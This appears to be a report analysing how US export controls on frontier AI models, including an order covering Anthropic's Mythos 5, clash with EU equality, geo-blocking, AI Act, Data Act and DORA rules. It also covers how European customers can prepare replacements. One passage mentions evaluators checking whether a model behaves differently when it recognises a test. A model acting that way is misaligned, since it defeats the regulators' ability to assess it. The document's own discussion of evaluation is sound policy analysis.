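Suppose BIS orders an American developer to keep its newest model from all foreigners, and the developer's Irish subsidiary now has reliable data on nationality. An American living in Paris keeps access while her French neighbour loses it. Does this difference in treatment break European equality law?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights offers limited help to customers who are not EU citizens. Article 21 forbids discrimination on grounds of nationality within the scope of the EU treaties, but its purpose is to stop member states from treating, for example, Italians worse than Germans. The Court of Justice has held that the equivalent treaty article does not cover differences in treatment between EU citizens and people from elsewhere. The Charter also mainly binds EU institutions and governments, and applies to private companies only in some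 cases.

EU rules against racial discrimination apply to private services, but they expressly exclude differences in treatment based on nationality. In *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017), a Danish lender demanded extra identity documents from a Danish citizen because he had been born in Bosnia. The Court of Justice found no discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, since country of birth does not by itself determine a person's ethnic origin. The judgment could give some support to a provider that only asked certain customers for more documents.

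The Geo-blocking Regulation, (EU) 2018/302, poses a much greater legal risk to the provider. It forbids traders to apply different general conditions of access to customers in the EU for reasons related to nationality, residence or place of establishment, and it covers electronically supplied services such as cloud computing. Article 4(5) allows a trader to refuse a customer when a legal provision prevents the sale, but the provision must be in EU law or in member state law that complies with EU law, so an American order does not qualify.

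The subsidiary would therefore probably break the Regulation by serving the American in Paris and refusing her neighbour. It could comply by withdrawing the model from everyone in the Union, because the Regulation prohibits unequal treatment but does not oblige anyone to offer a product. Lutnick's June order seems to have covered every destination as well as every foreign person, so Anthropic, with perfect nationality data, could have obeyed both laws by serving only Americans in the United States. An order that exempted Americans abroad would have been harder to reconcile with EU law.

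The Regulation protects people who live in the Union, whatever their nationality, and businesses established there, but only when they buy for their own use. It does not cover a situation confined to one member state, so a Chinese student in Berlin could probably invoke it against an Irish subsidiary but not against a German provider. The "general conditions" it refers to are the terms a trader offers to the public, such as those of a €20 monthly subscription, but not those of a negotiated contract for 1,000 H100s. For this reason, and because the Regulation does not mention ownership, an operator that turns down the Dublin software company because its parent is in Shenzhen is probably safe.

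National law can be stricter than EU law. Ireland matters most, since many American technology companies serve Europe from Dublin. Its Equal Status Acts treat nationality as part of the protected ground of race and apply to services offered to the public. They exempt actions that Irish law, EU law or the state's international obligations require, but again this does not cover actions required by a US regulation. A successful complainant can receive up to €15,000, which is a small sum for a developer unless thousands of people complain. In France, refusing someone a service because they belong, or do not belong, to a particular nation is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

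Employees have similar protection. Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the June directive applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Employers may ask about nationality for some purposes, and Anthropic says it collects job applicants' nationality, citizenship and right-to-work status. But Irish employment law also prohibits discrimination based on nationality, so a Dublin office that let only its American engineers work on a model would risk discrimination claims from its other engineers.

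A Dutch case suggests how a European court might treat a security argument. The Dutch government barred Iranian nationals without an exemption from certain nuclear courses and sites, in order to carry out a United Nations resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. In December 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the government had not adequately justified singling people out by nationality. A US letter about a chatbot is a weaker basis for such a rule than a UN resolution about nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to justify a broader one.

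### A check that might satisfy both sides

The United States has replaced a nationality test with a better one before. Under its separate arms export controls, European defence companies used to need approval for employees with a second or foreign nationality, which put the companies in conflict with equality and privacy law at home. In 2011 the State Department began to let employers screen these employees for substantive contacts with certain countries, including China, instead of excluding them because of their nationality. Regular travel to one of those countries or continuing ties with its government could indicate risk. These questions are more intrusive than asking about citizenship, so a company should ask them only of people who handle sensitive material.

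The remote-access rule doesn't require such personal information. An operator could base its checks on how much computing power a customer wants. It would ask every business customer only where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Customers that want more than about 76 H100s, a tenth of BIS's threshold, would also have to document their chain of ownership.

The Dublin company that wants 1,000 would show its documents to an accredited auditor in the EU, who would trace its ownership through the Dutch and Cayman holding companies to Shenzhen. Avellar and Grunewald propose accredited auditors for BIS's purposes, and there is no technical reason why some should not be European. The auditor would give the operator a dated certificate with the names of the companies and one conclusion, that the ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. Passports and shareholders' addresses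 would stay with the auditor, who would delete them when the period for disputes ends.

The operator includes the certificate and the number of chips in its licence application. If BIS wants the name of an individual shareholder, the Dublin company can ask that person to give it to BIS directly. American prosecutors can use the agreement on criminal cases. While the contract runs, the operator counts the chips each customer uses but doesn't look at the content. A person, not a program, decides whether to refuse a customer, and the customer can see the reason and correct a mistake.

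The EU's digital identity wallets may help consumers who must prove something about themselves. Member states have to offer the wallets by the end of 2026. A user can disclose one fact from a wallet without showing the whole document, so an adult could prove her age to a chatbot company without sending it an image of her face.

BIS has not said it would accept a European auditor's certificate, and it may suspect that an auditor paid by the customer will miss things. No data-protection authority has approved such a scheme either. A buyer could still hide behind a nominee, a person who holds shares on paper for somebody else, and a provider that collects less information is less likely to notice. Parker Poe points out that China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may also stop companies from obtaining ownership data, so the Shenzhen parent might have a legal reason not to answer.

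Careful design also would not help with another order like the one in June. If BIS forbids access by foreigners as such, the provider needs to know who is a foreigner. A wallet could reveal only that fact, which would meet much of the GDPR objection. But the provider would still be refusing European residents because of their nationality, and the Geo-blocking Regulation has no exception for checks that reveal nothing else.

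## Can an AI developer satisfy both regimes at once?

An AI developer can usually obey both US export controls and the EU AI Act, because export controls mostly prohibit supplying things and the Act rarely requires a developer to supply anyone. A developer barred from serving Europeans can leave the European market without breaking the Act. It faces serious difficulty only with the few things the Act requires it to hand over, especially to the officials who inspect its models.

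Clashes between the two regimes fall into three groups:

- In a contradiction, one government orders what the other forbids, so the developer has to break one of the two laws.
- With a burden, the developer can obey both governments, but only by spending money, waiting for a licence or giving up customers. A provider under a US order against foreigners, for instance, can avoid discriminating between neighbours in Paris by withdrawing its model from the whole EU.
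- In a policy difference, the governments want different things, but neither requires what the other forbids.

### Is showing a model to the AI Office an export?

An AI Office inspection is normally just a burden for a developer, but BIS could make compliance conflict with US export controls by issuing a single letter. Suppose the AI Office investigates an American developer's newest model in 2027, finds the documents insufficient and asks for the source code and weights. Sending either to Brussels would be an export under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*.

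Inviting the evaluators to San Francisco would not necessarily help, because releasing technology or source code to them there would be a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a developer can release technology by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or by talking about it with them. The EAR's definition of a foreign person includes foreign governments and international organisations, so Commission officials have no special status.

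But an export needs a licence only if a rule requires one. BIS deleted the control-list entry for model weights in November 2026, so most weights can probably go to Belgium without a licence, and so can ordinary training code. BIS might still argue that a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 belongs under the existing entries for hacking tools. If it did, the evaluators' nationality would matter too, because US law treats showing controlled technology to a Chinese expert in Brussels as a reexport to China. The European Commission lets a provider object to an expert for lacking independence or competence, but not because of nationality.

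An order like Lutnick's of June 2026, which made no exception for regulators, would completely change a developer's position. The June order did not obstruct the AI Office at the time, because the Office had no enforcement powers until August. The detailed rules on access to models took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

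Even then, the two regimes would conflict less than they appear to. If BIS bars all foreigners from a model, the developer has to take it off the European market, and the Commission has less reason to inspect it, though it can still investigate what the provider did earlier. The worst case for the developer is an order that lets Europeans use the model but keeps the weights in the United States, because the model is then still on sale in Europe and the Commission's powers apply in full. If the Commission insists on the weights and BIS refuses a licence, the developer would almost certainly accept a European fine rather than face an American prosecution.

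### What the developer can hand over

The table shows the likely position for a typical American model. The third column applies if an order, like Lutnick's, requires a licence for all foreign persons.

| What the AI Office wants | No special US order | Order covering all foreign persons | What the developer could offer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports and training summaries | No licence | No licence, since the EAR do not cover published information | Nothing else needed |
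| Unpublished test results and risk assessments | Usually no licence | Probably no licence if they reveal little about how to build the model | A version without the technical details |
| Use of the model through an interface | No licence | Licence, on the Commerce Department's reading | Results of tests that Americans run in the United States |
| Source code | Probably no licence | Probably a licence | A description of what the code does, and a review by American experts |
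| Weights | Probably no licence | Licence | Experiments on the developer's own machines, if BIS allows the results to leave |

Technical documentation is harder to classify than it appears in the table. The AI Act requires a provider to describe its design choices and training methods. A description detailed enough to help a rival build the model is much closer to controlled "technology" than a list of test scores.

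BIS might also worry about who else will read a document after a developer submits it to the European Commission. If the Commission used an American developer's technical report in a case against a Chinese developer, the Chinese company's outside lawyers and experts might see it. The Commission can withhold a document from them in exceptional circumstances, so an American developer should mark sensitive passages when it submits the report.

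Encryption only partly solves the problem. Under the EAR, sending software or technology abroad is not an export if strong encryption protects it from end to end and the sender meets a few other conditions. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted copy of the weights in Brussels without exporting them. But BIS requires the same permission for using a password or key to release the contents as for exporting them. The Commission's rules also treat a file that is "inoperable or unusable" as not received, so a copy that stayed encrypted would not count as a submission.

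A better compromise is to let the evaluators work on the model without taking a copy. The access the Commission requests must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If evaluators are testing whether a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, they need to question a version without its usual filters, but they don't need the weights. If they are testing whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, they may have to study its internal activity. Even then, they could write the experiment, have the developer run it on its own servers and receive only the measurements.

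The developer could not use this arrangement to slow the investigation. The Commission can specify the speed and capacity it needs, and the provider must not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation. The evaluators would mainly worry about whether the developer had run the experiment on the model it sells. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, recorded at launch, would help them check this, although they would still have to trust the machine that computed the fingerprint.

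The Commission could also appoint American citizens working in the United States as its independent experts. Showing them the weights isn't an export. Sending their report to Brussels might be, if it explained how the model worked, but a finding that the safeguards fail in 4% of attempts would reveal very little. Suitable experts would be hard to find, because the Commission has to take into account any contracts an expert has had with AI providers in at least the past 12 months, and American testing organisations often work with the developers. European politicians may also question why the EU is relying on Americans to check American companies.

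Logging could cause a smaller dispute. BIS might grant a licence on condition that the developer logs what the evaluators do, while the Commission may order the developer to switch logging off. The Commission can order this only to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, so both might accept a log that records when the evaluators connected and which files they copied, but not the questions they asked.

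### An exception for inspectors, and the time to ask for one

American law already has a licence exception, called GOV, that lets exporters send goods and software to Euratom, the European nuclear community, for official safeguards work (Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. § 740.11 Governments, international organizations, and international inspections*, an older copy of the text). Euratom's nuclear inspectors are European Commission staff. BIS could write a similar exception for the AI Office, with conditions on how the material is stored and who may see it.

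The existing exception, GOV, probably would not cover the AI Office. Apart from nuclear safeguards, it applies to "cooperating governments". In an old answer to exporters' questions, BIS named France, Ireland and Singapore, among others, but not the EU. A French government agency might qualify if it tested a model for official French purposes, but it is less clear that it would qualify when working for the Commission. GOV is unlikely to help anyone if BIS has demanded an individual licence for every foreign person.

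If no exception applies, the developer should raise the problem early. According to the European Commission, the AI Office may begin a structured dialogue about a provider's tests and safeguards before it requests access to the model. A sensible developer would use that time to ask BIS whether it needs a licence. American agencies normally have 90 days to decide an application, but time spent waiting for more information may not count towards that limit.

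If the Commission's deadline comes first, the provider can request an extension before it passes. The Commission considers whether the provider has given good reasons and whether delay would harm the investigation. A developer has a strong case if it applied for its US export licence promptly rather than waiting until the last day. The Commission may, but need not, fine a provider that fails to grant access, and it would find it hard to justify a large fine against a company that had offered every lawful alternative.

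### Models that go to Americans first

A US-first release is a policy difference rather than a legal conflict, because the AI Act doesn't entitle Europeans to a model on the day Americans get it, or at all. When Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for approved American organisations in June 2026, it obeyed US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick without breaching the Act.

The developer has to track where its approved customers use the model. If an American bank gets early access and its security team in Frankfurt starts using the model, the developer might have placed it on the EU market and taken on the duties that follow, even though no European bank can buy it. The developer could avoid this by limiting access to the bank's American offices, but then the Frankfurt branch couldn't use the model.

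Europeans complain mainly about lost time. Anthropic had been sharing an earlier Mythos model with selected organisations since April 2026 through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join the project. Lutnick sent his letter eleven days later. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access".

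Shamir (2026), an analyst at RAND Europe, says in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that the EU obtained Mythos about two months after the first American organisations, but he seems to count the invitation as access. He expected the June order to do Europe little economic harm in the short term because other models could do most of the same work, but he made an exception for some cyber-defence. This exception matters because a hospital in Lyon often runs the same software as one in Boston, and attackers can study a published American patch to find the vulnerability that the Lyon hospital hasn't fixed yet.

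Anthropic had left the EU out of the first group well before Lutnick intervened, so Washington was not the only reason for Europe's late start. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggests that the company may have wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks or bureaucracy. He calls the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and says its British counterpart has a proven record. The EU can address that objection without anyone's permission by hiring good testers and keeping their work confidential.

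### What Anthropic told the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about this on 14 July 2026, two weeks after Lutnick had lifted the controls. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy. Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a technical staff member who had joined in April, according to SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*.

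White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Greenberg acknowledged the past month had brought "additional geopolitical complexity". He said Anthropic would keep working with the US government towards a "sustainable framework" that would give customers and governments around the world some predictability. He also welcomed the company's talks with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA.

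The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak asked how Anthropic would protect people in Europe as well as the United States, and how it would keep the model from becoming a weapon "for geopolitical gain". Greenberg pointed to Project Glasswing, which by then included about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. He said participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in its first month, and that competitors would probably have models with similar abilities within months.

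That forecast makes early access more urgent, because two months is a large part of the time defenders have before other companies release such models. But it does not answer van Sparrentak's question about geopolitics. Greenberg promised to cooperate with both governments, but in White's account he did not say what Anthropic would do if they gave it opposite orders. Van Sparrentak later told Politico that the hearing had made clear that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe". This seems unfair to a company that had just spent 18 days trying to get its foreign customers back, although sending a recently hired engineer to a policy hearing was bound to annoy the committee.

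Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told the committee that a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI offered "a blueprint to organize access to the models", including the choice of trusted users. So European officials also expect some organisations to get the strongest models before others, and their disagreement with Washington is partly about the choice of those organisations.

### A model that Washington permits and the Commission restricts

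The two regimes also differ in policy if BIS allows an American developer to sell a model abroad but the Commission orders the model off the EU market. The developer can obey the Commission without breaking any US export rule, because US rules permit the export but don't require it. The developer loses its European sales of the model and may ask Washington to complain on its behalf.

A developer trying to avoid such an order could commit itself to something that US law later forbids. Suppose it promises the Commission that European security researchers will always have access to the model, and the Commission makes the promise binding. If BIS then bars foreigners from using the model, keeping the promise would break US law, while breaking it would allow the Commission to reopen the closed case. The developer should therefore make any such promise subject to export law and say what it will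 offer if BIS intervenes. The Commission may not like the clause, but even an unconditional promise gives it less assurance than it appears to, because BIS can block access overnight.

### When a European product loses its model

If the US suddenly cuts off foreign access to an American model, the burden falls mostly on the developer's customers. Suppose that in 2028 a company in Lyon sells a program that ranks job applicants and runs on an American model, and BIS orders the developer to cut off all foreigners. EU law does not require the Lyon company to keep selling its program, so the order does not put it in conflict with EU law. But the company still has duties for the programs it has already sold.

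Recruitment programs are high-risk systems under the AI Act. The Lyon company must keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the program on the market and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also report and investigate serious incidents. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the program's role in the decision. If she complains in the month after the shutdown, neither the employer nor the Lyon company can run her application through the model again. They can still answer her if they kept the exact instructions, the model's version number and its output, but they will struggle if they kept only a score.

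Replacing the model may change how the program ranks the same applicants. It can also count as a "substantial modification", in which case the company must reassess whether the program meets the Act's requirements before putting it back on sale. The company can do this assessment itself for a recruitment program, but the tests take time, and its customers are hiring in the meantime.

The company also relies on the developer for information about the old model, which the AI Act requires the developer to supply. If the US order covers technical information as well as the model, the developer may need a licence to provide any new explanation. A developer can reduce the damage by giving customers full documentation at launch, since BIS cannot take back files they have already lawfully received.

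### Incident reports that contain dangerous details

Reporting incidents is usually a burden too. Suppose an attacker uses an American model to shut down a Dutch water company's pumps. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer should send its first report to the AI Office within two days, the deadline for serious disruptions of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. Both are much shorter than the 90 days US agencies have to decide on a licence.

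The developer's engineers might have the attack code the model wrote. The EAR control some technology for developing software that breaks into computers, but they exempt the exchange of necessary information about an incident or vulnerability with the people responsible for fixing it. The water company's security staff and the maker of the pump software clearly fit this description. The AI Office fits it less well, because it supervises the developer and doesn't repair anything.

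The developer can therefore send the attack code to the people who need it and tell the AI Office what happened, which safeguards failed and what it is doing about them. The Code of Practice lets companies add to their first report later, which leaves time to apply for a licence if the AI Office needs more. The two regimes would conflict only if the Commission demanded the attack code and BIS refused permission to share it. The Commission would rarely have a good reason to demand the code, because it can judge whether a filter failed without being able to repeat the attack.

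### Where one regime helps the other

The US and EU agree most closely on the need for developers to protect model weights from theft. The Code of Practice calls for signatories to secure unreleased weights against outside hackers and their own employees, for instance by encrypting the weights, limiting access and letting outsiders test the defences. The US AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, had a similar aim. According to the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, one of the rule's exceptions would have let companies headquartered in certain countries receive controlled weights if they stored them in a facility that met listed security guidelines.

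Now that BIS has rescinded that rule, the European Code is more specific than US export law about how to protect weights. A developer that follows the Code would also have a good answer if BIS asked how it keeps its model from Chinese intelligence. A developer that satisfies BIS may not satisfy the Code, because it could exclude foreigners and still leave its weights exposed to a dishonest American employee.

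American chip licences focus mainly on the hardware and its buyers. Besides customer checks, the January 2026 rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, requires a qualified outside laboratory to test what the chips in every shipment can do before it leaves the United States. This shows whether the chips match the licence application, but not what anyone will train on them. The Code's tests examine the finished model. Both sets of checks cover account security, since a stolen password can let an intruder into a rented cluster or a restricted model.

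Developers could save the most work by using the same tests for both regimes. The Code asks them to examine four dangers, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The voluntary American review under Executive Order 14409 is mainly about hacking. A developer could therefore run one thorough set of hacking tests and send the results to both governments. This would not work with the US government's classified tests, because the AI Office would have to accept a score without seeing the questions.

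The same result could also have different consequences. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic relied on the first, narrower test in June when it showed that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed officials. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the broader test, since a government cannot call back an ability once it has spread. He also expects agencies to drift towards it because it is easier to apply than the narrower test, which would require them to know what every other model in the world can do.

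The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release under agreements with the major developers. Hoefer argues that the government still lacks a published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. In Europe, the Code of Practice partly fills that gap by making developers decide in advance how much risk they will accept and what they will do if a model exceeds that level. A developer could show BIS the same limits and test results before a launch. BIS would not have to accept them, but its officials would have better evidence than another company's account of a jailbreak.

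## What can a European cloud customer do when access is cut?

When access stops, a European customer can usually do little except switch to something else, so its best protection is a replacement it has already tested. Standard contracts let American providers obey their government immediately and pay almost no compensation. EU law makes it easier to leave a provider, but in practice it can't force one to continue a service that US law forbids.

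### What the contracts allow

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promises in its customer agreement to give 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function that a customer is using (AWS, 2026). If it must act sooner to "comply with law", it owes only as much notice as is reasonably practicable. AWS may also end the whole contract immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities". That wording covers informal requests, like the one US officials reportedly made to OpenAI in June 2026, as well as formal orders like Lutnick's.

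AWS normally gives a departing customer 30 days to retrieve its data, but it does not promise this when it ends the contract at a government's request. It also makes customers responsible for their own backups. A company that keeps the only copy of its records on AWS is therefore taking a serious risk.

AWS can instead suspend a customer whose use might expose AWS to liability. The customer still owes any fees for the suspension period and gets no service credits, the discounts that providers give for outages.

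The AWS agreement excludes liability for lost profits and for the service being unavailable. It caps most other liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A bank that paid €200,000 in that period and lost €3 million could recover at most €200,000. It would probably recover nothing, because AWS does not break the contract by using a right the contract gives it. Customers in the EU have had separate liability wording since September 2025, according to AWS's *Recent Changes*. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but few providers would accept unlimited liability for their own government's actions.

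Model developers protect themselves in much the same way. ConductAtlas quotes Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, under which the company "will have no liability" for any consequences of a suspension, including lost data and profits. Anthropic may suspend the service if the law prohibits it or if one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts it off. OpenAI may suspend service "if we are required to do so by law" and promises only to try to give advance notice.

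AWS customers also promise to obey all laws that apply to their use of the service, which can include the EAR. An engineer in Madrid who gets around a ban by borrowing an American colleague's account would probably break the contract and, on the Commerce Department's reading, might also break export law.

### Refunds and force majeure

Anthropic generally does not refund payments for programming access, but it seems to have offered some subscribers partial refunds in June. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) relays a Forbes report that the offer was open to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. Businesses could still spend their credit on Anthropic's other models. Their main loss was probably the time their engineers took to adapt software to a weaker model, which refunds do not cover.

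Consumers in the EU have stronger rights than businesses. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, someone who loses access to a €20 monthly subscription for 18 of 30 days could claim back up to €12, though less if other models still worked.

A provider that stops serving a business will usually plead force majeure, which excuses a party from performing when an outside event prevents it. Most commercial contracts have a force majeure clause, which often lists government orders. If the contract has no such clause, national law decides. The French Civil Code requires an event that the party could not control, could not reasonably have foreseen when it signed, and could not avoid by taking appropriate measures.

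Lutnick's order would probably have met that test for contracts signed before June 2026. A customer could still argue that the provider brought the order on itself. If a court believed David Sacks's account of Anthropic's refusals, the shutdown would look less like an event outside Anthropic's control. But the customer would have to prove this with evidence of confidential dealings between Anthropic and the White House.

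If force majeure excuses the provider from supplying the service, the customer may not have to pay for it. Under German law, a customer generally owes nothing for a service that has become impossible to provide. French law lets a customer withhold payment if the provider's failure is serious enough. The contract may choose a different law, often that of Ireland or Luxembourg, where many American technology companies have their European subsidiaries.

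The EU's Data Act also limits unfair terms about data that one business imposes on another. It presumes that a term is unfair if the term stops a customer from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends. For contracts signed since 12 September 2025, this may give AWS customers a chance to collect their data even though the agreement does not promise them one.

### Resellers

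A reseller has to answer to its own customers for a shutdown it did not cause. AWS forbids ordinary customers to resell its services, so a reseller needs a separate agreement. A company that builds its own product on AWS has a similar problem, because the standard agreement requires it to defend AWS against claims arising from disputes with the product's users.

Suppose a software company in Lille promises a hospital 99.9% availability and a penalty of €5,000 for each day it falls short. If AWS cuts it off for 18 days, the company may owe the hospital €90,000 and recover nothing from AWS. The company can plead force majeure, but if it signed the contract in 2027, a French court might ask why a seller of American AI had not foreseen another order like the one in June.

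The company can reduce this risk by giving itself the same right to suspend that AWS has, and by naming the replacement model it will use. In return, it should promise to pass on any warning at once and to return the hospital's data. It should not restore the service secretly through an American affiliate, because knowingly helping someone evade a licence requirement violates the EAR.

### Switching under the Data Act

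The Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers since 12 September 2025. A provider may require no more than two months' notice. It then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. During the move it must help the customer and keep the service running, and afterwards it must keep the data available for at least 30 days. From 12 January 2027 it must not charge for switching.

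These rules work well when a provider raises its prices, but they are too slow when access is cut suddenly. A customer who gave two months' notice on the day of the June shutdown could have had to wait until 12 August for the move to begin, six weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls.

The Act was also written for providers that are still free to serve their customers. If US law forbids the service, the duty to keep it running will not help the customer much. The right to retrieve data should be more useful, because an American company can usually return a Spanish bank's files without giving it the forbidden model.

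Customers can take their inputs and outputs with them but not the provider's trade secrets. A bank that paid to adapt an American model to its own code would keep its examples and the model's answers but lose the adapted model. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal to reduce dependence on foreign clouds, acknowledges that the Data Act makes switching easier but does little to increase the supply of European services.

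### What banks must prepare

Banks must plan for losing access. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to manage the risks of depending on outside technology. If a service supports a critical or important function, the bank needs a documented and tested exit plan that includes an alternative and a way to move its data. This requirement might cover an AI model that checks the software behind card payments, but it would not cover one that only drafts marketing emails.

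Before signing, the bank must also assess concentration risk, including how easily it could replace the provider and whether it already relies on the same company for other important services. Looking only at the names on its contracts can understate this risk, because a bank that buys one model from Anthropic and another through Microsoft still depends on the US government for access to both.

DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period during which the provider continues the service. That protects a bank when a provider decides to leave the market. But under a US export ban, the provider would almost certainly breach the contract rather than break US law, leaving the bank with a claim for damages that the contract probably caps.

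Under DORA, European supervisors oversee the technology companies that matter most to finance. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can make recommendations to these companies, and national authorities can, as a last resort, tell a bank to stop using one of them, but neither can make BIS grant a licence. DORA helps with an export ban mainly by making a bank find and test a substitute before it loses access.

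### Gatekeeper duties

The Digital Markets Act restricts "gatekeepers", large platforms that many businesses need in order to reach their customers. On 24 June 2026, while Fable 5 was switched off, the European Commission preliminarily found that AWS and Microsoft Azure should be designated gatekeepers for cloud services. *Brussels vs. Brussels*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds, but that the Commission pointed to their entrenched customers and high switching costs. If the Commission designates them, they will have at most six months to comply.

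Gatekeepers must not obstruct switching or impose disproportionate conditions on customers who leave. They must also let business customers retrieve the data those customers generate. These duties could make a bank less dependent on its cloud provider before a crisis. They would not require AWS to serve customers US law bars it from serving, and AWS would not be abusing its market position by obeying that law.

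CSIS criticises the Commission for applying an act designed for consumer platforms to companies that already have duties under the Data Act. It warns that overlapping rules could discourage AWS and Microsoft from building data centres in Europe, while smaller competitors struggle with the uncertainty. The warning about investment is plausible, though AWS also makes it, in its own interest. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers* (2026) adds that the move risks angering Washington, so a measure meant to reduce Europe's dependence could also damage the relationship it relies on for access.

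### Four replacements for one bank

Suppose a bank in Madrid uses Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in its payment software. The table compares four replacements the bank could prepare. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

| Replacement | US control that still applies | What the bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| A model from a second American developer | An order against that developer, or a rule covering all American developers | Little, if the two models are equally good |
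| An open-weight model at a European provider using American chips | The EAR's rules on the chips, including their resale and replacement | The difference between open and closed models |
| A "sovereign" cloud run by an American company's EU subsidiary | Orders to the parent, and controls on the chips, software and models it supplies | The newest closed models, if the cloud does not offer them |
| An open-weight model on the bank's own chips | The EAR's rules on the chips, but normally not on published weights | The same difference in ability, plus the work of running the system |

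Switching to a second American developer is the cheapest option to prepare and would have worked in June, when Lutnick's order covered only Anthropic. The bank should check that the second service is independent of the first. Buying Claude from AWS instead of Anthropic does not help if Anthropic has to withdraw the model everywhere, and AWS's agreement lets AWS end the contract if a company that supplies its technology stops doing so. A published rule for all American developers, which Mayer Brown suggested as a better legal basis for future controls, would make this option useless.

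Open-weight models avoid that danger but are weaker at the bank's task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The testers gave models 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

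In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference. Developers have released newer models since July.

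These tests measure how well models carry out attacks, while the bank wants to find and repair weaknesses. The skills overlap, because writing a working attack shows which flaws are urgent, but plenty of defensive work is easier than writing one. Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the demonstration that had alarmed officials in June, and a bank with many unpatched systems could probably use Kimi K3 for months before it needed a better model.

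Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If the bank stores each one in 4 bits, the weights take up 1.4 trillion bytes. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory, so the model needs at least 18 of them, and in practice perhaps 32 to leave room for the bank's code. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, renting 32 costs about $560,000 a year. This rental is far below BIS's threshold for remote access, which would not apply to a Spanish-owned bank anyway.

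Nobody can take back a model that the bank has already downloaded, but the bank's supervisor might object to a Chinese one, and Moonshot might not publish its next model. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the bank should run it on an isolated network with copies of the bank's software. A European open-weight model, such as one from Mistral, might be easier to defend politically, but the bank would have to test whether it finds as many flaws.

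The bank doesn't have to buy chips if it rents from a European provider. *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, uses SemiAnalysis rankings to argue that few European providers are good enough for frontier work. In April 2026, only three providers with headquarters in the EU reached the top three tiers: Scaleway in France, GCORE in Luxembourg and Nebius, which emerged from the Russian company Yandex.

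That evidence is less damaging than it sounds. Scaleway and GCORE are in the same tier as AWS and Google Cloud. ICLE also accepts that European clouds can run open-weight models well enough for many purposes, and the bank only wants to run a finished model. The lack of the American model will probably matter more to the bank than the provider's quality.

The "sovereign" cloud is the hardest of the four to judge. AWS opened one in Brandenburg in January 2026, with European staff and German subsidiaries, and says the cloud can keep running if its connection to the rest of AWS is cut. This should protect stored files and ordinary programs for some time. But under the EAR, a subsidiary incorporated in Germany is a foreign person, so an order like Lutnick's would forbid the American parent from supplying the model even to its own subsidiary. BIS could also stop updates and new chips. Keeping the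 data in Germany may help against American demands for information, but it would not prevent these restrictions.

The Madrid bank could sensibly use a second American model for everyday failures and keep an open-weight model ready for a wider ban. It could test every model each quarter on 200 old vulnerabilities from its own software. If Fable 5 found 160 and the open-weight model found 110, the bank could estimate how much extra work its human testers would face and would have evidence for its DORA exit plan.

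### The Cloud and AI Development Act

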